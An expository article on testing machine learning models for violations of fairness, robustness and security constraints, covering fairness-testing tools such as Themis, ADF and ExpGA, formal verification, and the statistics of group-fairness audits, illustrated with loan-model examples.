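# Testing machine learning models for violations of fairness, robustness and security constraints

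## What is a violation, and how can one look for it?

A machine learning model is a function that a training algorithm fits to examples. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, which they measure by counting its right answers on examples held back from training. Many models must also meet requirements that accuracy does not measure. A bank may want its loan model to give the same answer to a man and a woman with the same finances. The maker of a road-sign classifier wants its output to stay the same when a sign has a few specks of dirt on it, and a hospital wants assurance that nobody can recover patients' records from its diagnostic model. A precise statement of such a requirement is a *constraint*, or specification. A *violation*, or counterexample, is concrete evidence that a model does not meet the constraint, which may be an input, a pair of inputs or a measured statistic.

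Systematic testing of learned models is much newer than testing of ordinary software. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers, 85% of which had appeared since 2016. Of these, 93 dealt with correctness or robustness, 12% with fairness, and fewer than six papers with privacy. Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, was the subject of 119 papers, compared with three on unsupervised learning and one on reinforcement learning. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, March 2019) set out a programme for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to test models against explicit specifications, train them to meet those specifications, and prove formally that they do.

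### What accuracy leaves out

Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model h as the probability that its answer h(x) matches the right answer c(x) when the input x comes from the distribution of future inputs. Since future inputs aren't available, developers estimate this probability by the share of right answers on the held-out set. Both quantities are averages that weight each kind of input by how often it occurs, so a total failure on very rare inputs barely lowers either one.

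Kohli and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. When someone adds faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 0.0078, the classifier labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal this failure because an ordinary collection of photographs does not contain the altered picture. Models can also fail without malicious tampering. The same group's software agents navigated mazes as well as people did on average, but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes that random sampling almost never produced.

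The held-out set for a loan model contains each applicant once, with one sex and one race, so it doesn't show how the model would treat the same applicant if their race were different. If the labels are past loan officers' decisions, a model will also score higher for reproducing the officers' prejudices.

### Constraints on a loan model

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses an imaginary program called LOAN, which takes an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount, and outputs yes or no. Race has two invented values, green and purple. Let a stand for the protected attribute (the characteristic the decision should not depend on, here race) and z for everything else about the applicant, and let h = 1 mean that the program approves the loan.

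**Individual fairness**, in the form that testers mostly use, requires that changing the protected attribute alone never changes the answer:

h(a, z) = h(a′, z) for all a, a′ and z.

An applicant for whom this fails is an *individual discriminatory instance*. Galhotra and colleagues call the share of such inputs the causal discrimination score; *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses the name "dependency fairness" for the constraint itself. An older and broader idea, from Dwork and colleagues in 2012, is that similar people should get similar outcomes. It requires a measure of how similar two people are for the purpose at hand, which is hard to obtain. Changing only the protected attribute avoids the need for such a measure because it compares people who are identical in every other respect.

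**Demographic parity** compares rates between groups:

Pr(h = 1 | A = green) = Pr(h = 1 | A = purple).

If LOAN approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, the gap is 0.42. Constraints that require some rate to be equal across groups, within a tolerance, are called *group fairness* constraints. A model can satisfy individual fairness but violate parity. Suppose older customers have larger savings and the model uses only savings. Changing an applicant's age then never changes the answer, but older people still get loans more often. Conversely, a model with a gap of zero can still discriminate in individual cases that cancel out.

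**Equalised odds**, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, brings in the true outcome Y, where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay:

Pr(h = 1 | A = green, Y = y) = Pr(h = 1 | A = purple, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalised odds requires each group to have the same chance of a loan among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the requirement for those who would repay (y = 1). Conditioning on Y allows for groups that repay at different rates. Suppose 80% of green applicants and 60% of purple applicants would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to exactly those people, so it would miss demographic parity by 0.2. It would still satisfy equalised odds, because its approval rate in both groups would be 1 among repayers and 0 among defaulters.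 Hardt and colleagues consider ruling out the perfect model a serious fault in demographic parity.

**Local robustness** concerns small changes to one input x:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞, the L-infinity distance, is the largest change in any single feature. With each numerical feature scaled to run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, income, savings and requested amount may each move by one hundredth of their range, all at once. The inputs within reach form a box around x, the *perturbation set*. (Mathematicians call it a ball, whatever its shape.)

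Requiring the same at every x is too strict. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. For example, if a bank lends to some applicants but not others, two applicants whose finances differ by a penny can fall on opposite sides of its cutoff. The researchers therefore count a pair of neighbouring inputs as a violation only if the network's confidence in its answer for at least one of them is above a set threshold.

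A model that refuses everybody satisfies all of these constraints. They are requirements in addition to accuracy, so a test result on any of them means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

### Security

Security constraints are meant to hold against an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks on predictive models into evasion, privacy and poisoning attacks, and each class has a matching constraint.

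A model should *resist manipulated inputs*. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a deployed model to change its output. The constraint can be the same formula as for local robustness, but here an attacker picks x′. The attacker searches the perturbation set for even a single bad point, which random sampling might never hit.

It should *not leak its training data or itself*. An attacker who sends queries and studies the replies may work out whether a given person's record was in the training set, reconstruct parts of the data, or extract information about the model's weights. In the NIST taxonomy, these all count as privacy attacks, including theft of the model. The best-known formal constraint is differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's data can change the distribution of a training algorithm's results. The bound is written ε but is unrelated to the radius ε above.

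A model should also *withstand tampered training*. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of the training examples or the model's parameters. The attacker may want to make the model perform badly in general, or to plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger.

### One input, a pair, a population, a training procedure

Constraints differ in what it takes to show a violation, and this largely determines which methods can find one. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser et al., 2022) explains the simplest distinction with a bank's credit model. One run of the model is enough to check the rule "refuse anyone with no income". The rule "if the model refuses someone, and their income then falls, it should still refuse them" takes two runs, because neither answer is wrong on its own.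 Rules that relate k runs are called *k-safety properties*, and k can be larger than two. For a simulated moon lander, the paper requires that lowering the ground, which gives the craft more time, should not reduce its number of safe landings. Because the game involves chance, each test plays ten games from each of the two starting positions, for a total of twenty runs.

Checking local robustness around one chosen applicant involves one unknown, the altered input, and standard verification tools can handle it directly. Checking individual fairness across all applicants involves two unknowns, the two applicants being compared. *CertiFair* (2022) and, later, Athavale and colleagues reduce this harder problem to the easier one by combining two copies of the network into one larger network, which takes a pair of applicants as input and outputs a pair of decisions. A tool built for one input can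 then search over pairs, but it has to analyse a network twice the size.

Demographic parity and equalised odds depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria *oblivious*. A tester looks for a violation by measuring rates on a sample of people, because no single applicant or pair of applicants can violate demographic parity. The result therefore has a margin of error and depends on whom the tester sampled. Differential privacy constrains the training algorithm. It compares what the algorithm would produce from two datasets that differ in one record, so a tester has to analyse the algorithm or run it on data prepared for the purpose.

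### Judging an answer without an answer key

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is acceptable. A sorting program's output is easy to check, but a learned model's often isn't, because people build such models to answer questions whose answers they don't already have. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. Labelling by hand solves it on a small scale but costs too much when a search generates millions of inputs.

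Many of the constraints above avoid the problem because testers can check them without knowing the right answer. If LOAN approves a green applicant and refuses an otherwise identical purple one, it has discriminated, whoever deserved the loan. Galhotra and colleagues observe that comparing the two outputs is itself the oracle. This is a case of *metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 (Terragni, *From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). The tester states a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how outputs should relate when an input changes in a known way. A textbook example is sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program that computes sine violates this equality, it has a bug, even if nobody knows the sine of x. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. The same relation can be used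 to test any number of inputs.

Christakis and colleagues tested small models this way. They wrote ten relations for models trained on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, and their tool found violations of six in both a neural network and a decision tree.

Metamorphic relations have two weaknesses. Satisfying them is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement learning, stresses. A model that refuses everybody, for example, can satisfy them and still be wrong. A relation may also not hold for a particular input, which leads to a false alarm. This hardly matters when a test swaps a field in a loan form, but it matters a good deal for text, where a paraphrase can change the meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured both effects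 on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, which newer language models have since overtaken. They checked 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be genuine. The model's answer to the source input was wrong in roughly 37% of all test groups, but the relations raised an alarm in only 10% of all groups for these errors. They also raised an alarm in a further 11% of groups, where the source answer was right. Those alarms probably point to a fault in the follow-up answer, which a labelled test of the source input would have missed.

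### Four strategies, and what it means to find nothing

A tester can sample inputs, search for bad ones, try to prove that there are none, or build the constraint into training. The tester's access to the model limits which of these are possible. *White-box* testers have the model's weights and gradients, and can use the gradients to find the small change to an input that moves the output fastest. *Black-box* testers see only outputs, as outside auditors and customers usually do. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attackers as also knowing the training data, and place a range of grey-box cases between the two. They argue that this strong assumption is justified because it tests a system against the worst case.

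Suppose, then, that the tester finds no violation. What has the bank learned?

When **sampling** finds no violations, the result is evidence about how common they are. If a share p of inputs violates the constraint, the chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.003, this is about 5%, so a thousand draws without a violation make a violation rate above 0.3% unlikely. This conclusion holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled, and a rate of 0.3% would still affect 3,000 people among a million applicants.

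**Search** looks for the worst case. The tester uses gradients, or trial and error, to find inputs that break the rule, each of which is a definite violation. Kohli and colleagues report finding failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover, or missed altogether. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the search may be too weak. Kohli and colleagues also note that many image classifiers appeared robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of failures, whereas security requires an upper bound.

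Only **proof** supplies that upper bound. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a formal verifier as a tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Suppose LOAN approves whenever an internal score is above zero, and the verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every score in an applicant's perturbation set. If the range is 0.2 to 1.1, LOAN approves every input in the set. If it is −0.1 to 1.1, the verifier can't prove approval, but the true minimum might still be 0.05, with the range extending below zero only because the calculation is approximate.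 Failing to prove a property therefore doesn't show that the model violates it. For robustness, researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

A proof also guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects. Goodfellow and Papernot caution that each robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one known input, and no one can list in advance all the inputs that will matter.

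The remaining strategy is to **constrain training** by adding a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. Kohli and colleagues passed the whole perturbation set through the network layer by layer as a box, used the final box to compute a bound on the worst violation, and trained the network to reduce that bound. When such a penalty reaches zero, the constraint holds on the training examples. It may not hold for the next applicant, so the developer still has to sample, search or prove on the finished model.

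## Does the model treat two people differently when only a protected attribute differs?

To test a loan model for individual fairness, a tester needs pairs of applicants who are identical except for, say, their race. Judging a pair is easy, because two different answers are a violation, but choosing which applicants to test is harder. One public dataset, KDD, describes people by 19 attributes, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) puts the number of different people it could describe at 4.13 × 10¹⁵. That is too many to test, so testers either draw applicants at random or search for those whose result is likely to change with their race.

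### Random pairs

Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues built in 2017, draws applicants at random and needs only the model's outputs. The user supplies the program, a confidence level, a margin of error and an input schema. The schema lists each attribute and the values it may take, with numbers such as income sorted into ranges. Themis then works as follows:

1. It picks a value for every attribute at random, which gives an imaginary applicant, and runs the model.
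2. It changes the protected attribute to each of its other values in turn, leaves the rest alone, and runs the model again.
3. If an answer differs from the first one, it counts the applicant as an individual discriminatory instance and moves on to a new applicant.
4. It divides the count by the number of applicants drawn so far. This share, p, is its estimate of the causal discrimination score.

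After a minimum number of draws, Themis also computes the margin of error, z·√(p(1−p)/r), where r is the number of applicants drawn and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Themis stops once the margin of error falls below the margin the user chose. Suppose p settles at 0.1 and the user wants a margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence. Then r must be at least 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01², or about 3,460 applicants. A margin of 0.05 would require only about 140.

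The rule is unreliable when violations are rare. If the first draws contain no violation, p is 0, so the computed margin is also 0 and Themis stops. With a minimum of 100 draws, this would happen about 5% of the time for a model whose true score is 3%.

The causal score can reveal discrimination that a comparison of groups misses. In one version of the LOAN example, the program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups get loans at the same rate, so the group score is zero, even though LOAN uses a different method for each race. The causal score is the fraction of applicants who would get a different decision if only their race changed. If the random choice is independent of savings, 30% of applicants have enough savings to get a loan as green, and 70% of those would be refused as purple. The other 70% would be refused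 as green, and 30% of those would get a loan as purple. The causal score is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score is never larger than the causal score when both are measured over all possible applicants, where every combination of attributes is equally common and race is unrelated to savings. Among a bank's real customers, savings may be correlated with race, and the group score can then be larger.

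Themis can also look for every set of attributes on which a program discriminates beyond some threshold. With 13 attributes, there are 8,191 sets to check. Adding an attribute to a set can never lower the causal score, because anyone whose answer flips when race changes still counts when race *or* age may change. So if race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis can skip the 4,095 larger sets that contain race. In experiments, this pruning cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average. It cut the number from 215,000 to 457 for one program but by barely a sixth for another, and the savings were largest for the programs that discriminated most.

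The evaluation covered 20 software instances from eight systems, trained either on census records (to predict whether someone earns over $50,000) or on the German Credit data. Twelve instances used methods other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One was a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender. Its group score for gender was only 0.52%, but changing the gender changed its output for 11.27% of applicants. Its causal score for race, which it was not trained to protect, was 38.40%. The ordinary systems typically discriminated less than the ones designed to be fair, except for logistic regression.

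These results reflected poorly on the fairness methods of the time, though those methods had a different goal, equal rates between groups. The causal score can also mislead. A model that gives nearly all random applicants the same answer will score near zero, however it treats real ones. Testing more attributes together can raise the score, because an applicant counts toward it if any combination of their values changes the answer. One ordinary model scored 0.05% for race but 98.1% for race and country together. The census data list about 40 countries, so Themis could try many versions of each applicant and needed only one to get a different answer.

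### Directed search

Random draws work well for estimating how common violations are. But developers often want a large collection of violations to retrain the model on, and random draws find them slowly.

Aequitas, the next tool, searches in two phases. The *global* phase draws random applicants until it finds discriminatory instances. The *local* phase then makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of each one to look for more nearby. This works because trained models usually produce the same output for similar inputs. If a model approves a man and refuses an otherwise identical woman, raising both incomes slightly will probably leave both decisions unchanged, so the new pair will be a violation too. Aequitas also keeps a running estimate of which attributes are most productive to change. However, it uses the same estimate for all applicants, even though an attribute that matters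 for one person may not matter for another. It also often generates the same applicant twice.

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) introduced symbolic generation (SG), which adapts the search to each applicant. SG begins with LIME, a method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs for nearby inputs. It uses LIME to build a small decision tree, in which each applicant's path is a list of conditions, such as "income above $40,000 and savings below $5,000". SG then reverses one of the conditions, and a constraint solver constructs an applicant who fits the new list. This lets SG search regions that random draws might miss. In a test on four benchmarks with a limit of 1,000 test cases, switching off the directed part of the search reduced SG's average effectiveness from 43.9% to 25.2%. But constraint solvers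 are slow, and a small tree may approximate a neural network poorly.

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) replaces the solver with gradients, so it needs white-box access. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe its global phase in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. ADF takes a record x from the dataset and tries every other value of the protected attribute. If none changes the answer, it keeps the version x′ whose output differs most from that of x. It then computes how a small change in each of the other attributes would affect the network's error for x and for x′. If changing an attribute in the same direction increases the error for both, ADF moves that attribute one step in that direction in both. This pushes the pair towards the boundary between the two answers, and if one version crosses it before the other, ADF has found a violation.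 If neither crosses, it tries again, up to ten times.

ADF's local phase uses the gradients for the opposite purpose: to keep the two versions, which now get different answers, from getting the same one. It therefore mostly changes the attributes that have the least influence on the output, one step up or down at random.

A worked example from the census data starts with a man who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing from the record. The global phase changes several attributes at once, raising his hours to 41 and changing his country code from 100 ("missing") to 39, the highest valid code. The network now gives a different answer if only his sex is changed to female. The local phase then picks the working hours, which had a 61% chance of selection, and lowers them back to 40, producing a second discriminatory instance.

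Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on six-layer networks trained on three datasets, with six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. ADF and Aequitas each generated up to 1,000 applicants in the global phase and 1,000 more around every discriminatory instance they found. After removing duplicates, 40.89% of ADF's applicants were discriminatory instances, compared with 18.22% for Aequitas. ADF also found nearly 25 times as many in total, which Zhang and colleagues put down mainly to the better guidance that gradients give. Aequitas's duplicates were one reason why it covered fewer distinct applicants. SG does not separate its phases in the same way, so the researchers gave it and ADF 500 seconds each. Their success rates were almost equal, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG, but ADF found 6.5 times as many instances. Its advantage over SG was therefore mostly speed. (SG's code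 was not public, so SG ran in the ADF team's own reimplementation.)

EIDIG, a later tool, follows ADF's procedure but saves computation by reusing information from earlier gradients. ExpGA, also later, uses no gradients and needs only the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers. It was introduced in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022). ExpGA first picks records for which an explanation method ranks the protected attribute among the most important reasons for the decision. A genetic algorithm then keeps the records with the highest fitness, a score based on how far the model's probability shifts between two versions of the same record. It swaps attribute values between the records it keeps and changes some values at random. On tabular data, an average of 49% of ExpGA's candidates were discriminatory instances, and it took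 less than 0.2 seconds to find each one. Fan and colleagues report that it beat Aequitas, SG and ADF on both measures.

### Where the search starts

All these tools depend on the records they start from. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) describe a simple way to choose better ones. They flip the protected attribute throughout the training data, leave the labels unchanged, and train a second model on the result. If the attribute is sex, the second model learns to treat women as the original treats men, and vice versa. People for whom the two models give different predictions are therefore good candidates, and a direct check shows which of them are discriminatory instances.

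On average over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 41.5% of the 1,000 starting records chosen this way were already discriminatory instances. Clustering the data and picking from each cluster in turn, as SG, ADF and EIDIG do, gave 11.2%, and random selection gave 4.1%. The method took under three seconds, but it requires the training data and the means to train a second model, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

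The researchers then gave the new starting records to four existing tools and limited each tool to about 10,000 applicants. The table shows the average number of discriminatory instances the tools found.

| Tool | With its own starting records | With the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

Aequitas improved 26-fold and nearly caught up with the tools that use gradients. Much of its weakness had evidently been its random starting points.

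ADF deliberately searches where violations are common, so its 40.89% success rate is not the share of people the networks discriminated against. The 4.1% rate for random choice is much closer to what a bank would want to know, because it describes records drawn from the data without any search. That rate ranged from 0.7% for gender in the census data to 9.7% for race in Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants. Readers can't compare success rates between papers, because the papers use different networks and budgets. A search also can't show that no discriminatory instances remain, which would take a proof.

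### Could these people exist?

When one of these tools reports a violation, the model did give different answers to two inputs that differ in one attribute, but perhaps nobody could submit those inputs. Themis chooses each attribute independently, so it may produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate and thirty years of work experience. Changing only the sex of a married man can produce a woman whose relationship status is "husband". Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing one attribute without another that goes with it, such as age without education, may create unrepresentative people. ADF's validity check only keeps each attribute within its own range, so it allowed the country of the man with no recorded country to be changed to 39.

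Testing is even harder with text. In Zhang and colleagues' example of testing a toxic-comment classifier, ADF treats "Jews" as a neutral word and replaces it with the name of another ethnic group, as though the two were synonyms. The same difficulty arises when large language models are tested with paired prompts.

Some violations involve people who could not exist. A network learns from real records, so there is little reason to expect sensible answers on inputs far from them. A violation there may never affect anyone, and a developer who spends time on it has less time for violations that do. However, Galhotra and colleagues point out that restricting tests to realistic inputs can hide discrimination. It is also hard to decide which people are impossible. Du and Chen refuse to rule out any values of the protected attribute as impossible, because a rule against very young graduates, for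 example, would itself discriminate against gifted students.

One compromise is to run the test on a list of real or representative applicants, which Themis allows. The score then describes those people, but Themis gives no confidence level for it because the result depends on the quality of the list. Another is to generate people who resemble real ones. A tool called LIMI does this by searching a *latent space*, a compressed representation learned from real records, whose points can be converted back into plausible people. This does not seem to make violations rarer. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran several tools for an hour on each of a set of neural networks. On one network trained on census data, LIMI found 38,049 discriminatory instances, compared with 26,647 for ExpGA and 7,173 for Themis. But the counts don't show how realistic LIMI's people were.

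### Counting the same fault many times

Most of these papers rank tools by the number of discriminatory instances they find, which favours tools that report the same fault over and over. The two census records in ADF's worked example count as separate instances, though they differ by only one hour of work a week. When age was the protected attribute in the census data, ADF's global phase found 658 instances and both phases together found 256,980, or about 390 for each one found in the global phase.

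The instances found can be very repetitive. Akash and colleagues summarised those that ExpGA found in 12 census networks as rules about the other attributes. For one network, a single rule with two conditions covered 10,738 instances, 58% of the total. These may all have one cause, and a developer would learn more from the rule than from a list of the instances.

Varying the starting records also helps with repairs. Ma and colleagues grouped these records by the reasons for the model's decision and took some from each group. Models retrained on the instances that the tools then found had 11% to 45% fewer remaining violations, depending on the tool, than models retrained on instances found without this step. A count of distinct groups or regions would therefore measure a tool better than a count of instances.

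### What should change along with race?

The most serious objection is that these tests cannot detect discrimination by a model that never receives the protected attribute. In 2016, Amazon used software to decide which parts of American cities would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included. A tester could not have detected this by changing race in the input, because the input did not include race. The same is true of any loan model that receives an applicant's postcode but not their race. Ma and colleagues note that deleting protected attributes from the training data does not remove bias, because other attributes are correlated with them.

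Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, makes some use of such connections. It estimates from the training data which attributes the protected one influences directly, and picks the one with the strongest effect on the outcome. In the law school data, for example, race is most strongly connected with the admission test score. CausalFT then starts from pairs of people who may differ in both the protected attribute and the chosen one, and holds these two fixed while an existing tool changes the rest. Du and Chen tested CausalFT with six tools on eight datasets, four models and three measures of fairness. It improved the results considerably in 1,209 of 1,296 cases and added at most about 270 seconds.

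However, CausalFT uses the connection only to guide the search. The pairs it keeps at the end differ only in the protected attribute. If necessary, it forms such a pair by matching a generated person with a suitable record from the original data. It therefore finds more violations of the same constraint, but a model that relies on postcodes would still pass.

Akash and colleagues change the constraint. Their tool, Remi, alters both the protected attribute and whatever depends on it, so that "husband" becomes "wife" when the sex changes. They demonstrate it on a small hiring program that uses only the rank of an applicant's college and their years of experience. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group makes the college rank worse by five places. An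 applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th has a difference of −3, so the program hires them. If the same person belonged to the group, their college would be ranked 21st, the difference would be −8, and the program would reject them. Changing ethnicity alone would not reveal this, because the program doesn't use ethnicity. Remi found 2,250 such cases among 30,000 applicants.

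This comes closest to answering the objection, but it requires someone to specify which attributes depend on which others. In the hiring example, the researchers knew these dependencies because the population came from a program they could read. For a real bank, whether an applicant's income would have been different if they were of another race is a disputed question about society, and no test of the model can settle it. Akash and colleagues say they cannot verify such altered records for black-box models. For the neural networks, they took their pairs from Themis, ExpGA and LIMI.

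Remi also turns a list of violations into rules. It labels each pair as fair or unfair and trains a decision tree to tell them apart, and each branch that leads to "unfair" becomes a rule. The researchers call the result a *fairness invariant*. For a program that predicts reoffending, a single rule covered all 206 cases of discrimination by sex. It applied when the defendant was 20 or younger and had at most three prior offences. By contrast, the 12 census neural networks needed more than 400 rules each, with 14 to 19 conditions per rule on average, and these covered between 41% and 84% of the known instances. A few short rules covered many of these instances, but the full set was too complex to read as an explanation.

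The rules can also serve as guardrails. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system withholds the model's answer and passes the case to a person. In the hiring example, this reduced the number of discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent to a person the cases of 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated consistently. On one census network, guardrails reduced the number of discriminatory instances found with Themis from 7,173 to 4,111, while retraining the network on those instances raised it to 7,571. Guardrails succeed partly because a case that the model doesn't decide can't count as a violation. These people still need a decision, and whoever reviews their cases may discriminate too.

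## Do groups fare differently, and how many cases does it take to tell?

A loan model that uses postcodes but not race passes every test that changes only race. It may still approve far fewer purple applicants than green ones, which an auditor can see by comparing the two approval rates. The comparison requires a record of each person's group and decision, but no access to the model. In a sample, though, the two rates can differ a little by chance even when the model favours neither group.

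### A gap of six points

Suppose a model approves 150 of 500 green applicants (30%) and 120 of 500 purple ones (24%). The difference is 0.06. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to the next, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.24 × 0.76/500) ≈ 0.028.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.005 to 0.115. Zero lies outside it, so the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 applicants per group and the same two rates, the interval runs from −0.027 to 0.147. That range includes both zero and a gap of 14 percentage points, so the auditor can neither rule out chance nor call the model fair.

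If the true rates for two groups are 30% and 24%, an audit of 200 people per group has about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference, and an audit of 500 per group has about a 57% chance. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 860 people per group. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Since 1978, US employment regulators have also used the simpler *four-fifths rule*, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, so the model just meets the rule even though the difference is significant. If it had approved one fewer purple applicant, the ratio would have been 0.793 and the model would have failed. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.65 to 0.98, so we can't tell from these data whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

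A stricter definition of adverse impact combines the two tests. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, require a ratio below 0.8 and also a z-statistic of at least 1.96, where

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p̂ is the selection rate for the combined groups. In the loan example z is 2.14, so the model fails the significance test but passes the ratio test, and therefore shows no adverse impact. Using both tests helps because the ratio can easily fall below 0.8 by luck in a small sample, while a small difference in rates can be statistically significant in a large one. With 50,000 cases per group, for example, rates of 30% and 29% give a z of about 3.5.

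Approval rates of 95% and 85% have a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the second group is refused three times as often. Rates of 2% and 1% fail badly, with a ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only one percentage point. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

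### Criteria that cannot all hold

An auditor must also decide which rates to compare. Suppose 1,000 green and 1,000 purple people apply for loans, and 800 of the green applicants and 600 of the purple applicants would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, so it satisfies equalised odds.

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
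| Approved, would default | 60 | 120 |
| Share of borrowers who default | 7.7% | 18.2% |

Approved purple borrowers therefore default more than twice as often as approved green borrowers. The bank could lower the purple default rate to 7.7% by approving only 45 of the 400 purple applicants who would default. But it would then approve 11% of purple defaulters and 30% of green ones, which violates equalised odds.

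Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with an identity that holds within any group:

F = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × T.

F is the approval rate among people who would default, and T is the approval rate among people who would repay. The share of borrowers who repay is v, and the share of all applicants who would repay, called the *base rate*, is b. If two groups have the same v and T but different base rates, F must also differ, unless the model never lends to anyone who would default, in which case v is 1 and F is 0 in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for models that output a risk score.

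A public dispute over Compas, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, arose because the two sides judged fairness by different criteria. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Compas had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The tool's maker replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings were correct, and no imperfect tool could have met both criteria, because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. An auditor who picks the criterion after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one that the model fails, and the model's owner can often find one that it passes.

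Criteria that use the true outcome also need more data. A test of equal opportunity on the 500 purple applicants could use only the 300 or so who would repay. A bank can't identify all of them, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Fair on average, unfair in the parts

Suppose LOAN approves every green man and every purple woman, and refuses all green women and purple men. If the four groups are equally large, approval rates are 50% for each race and 50% for each sex. An audit of race and an audit of sex would both pass it. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu called this *fairness gerrymandering*, and proposed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) to audit every subgroup that some class of rules can define, such as "purple women over 50". For each subgroup g they require

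Pr(g) × |Pr(h = 1 | g) − Pr(h = 1)| ≤ γ,

where Pr(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. Weighting by size keeps the auditor from chasing noise in tiny subgroups, but it also leaves those subgroups with little protection. If a model approves 30% of all applicants and nobody from a subgroup that makes up 2% of them, the left-hand side is only 0.006.

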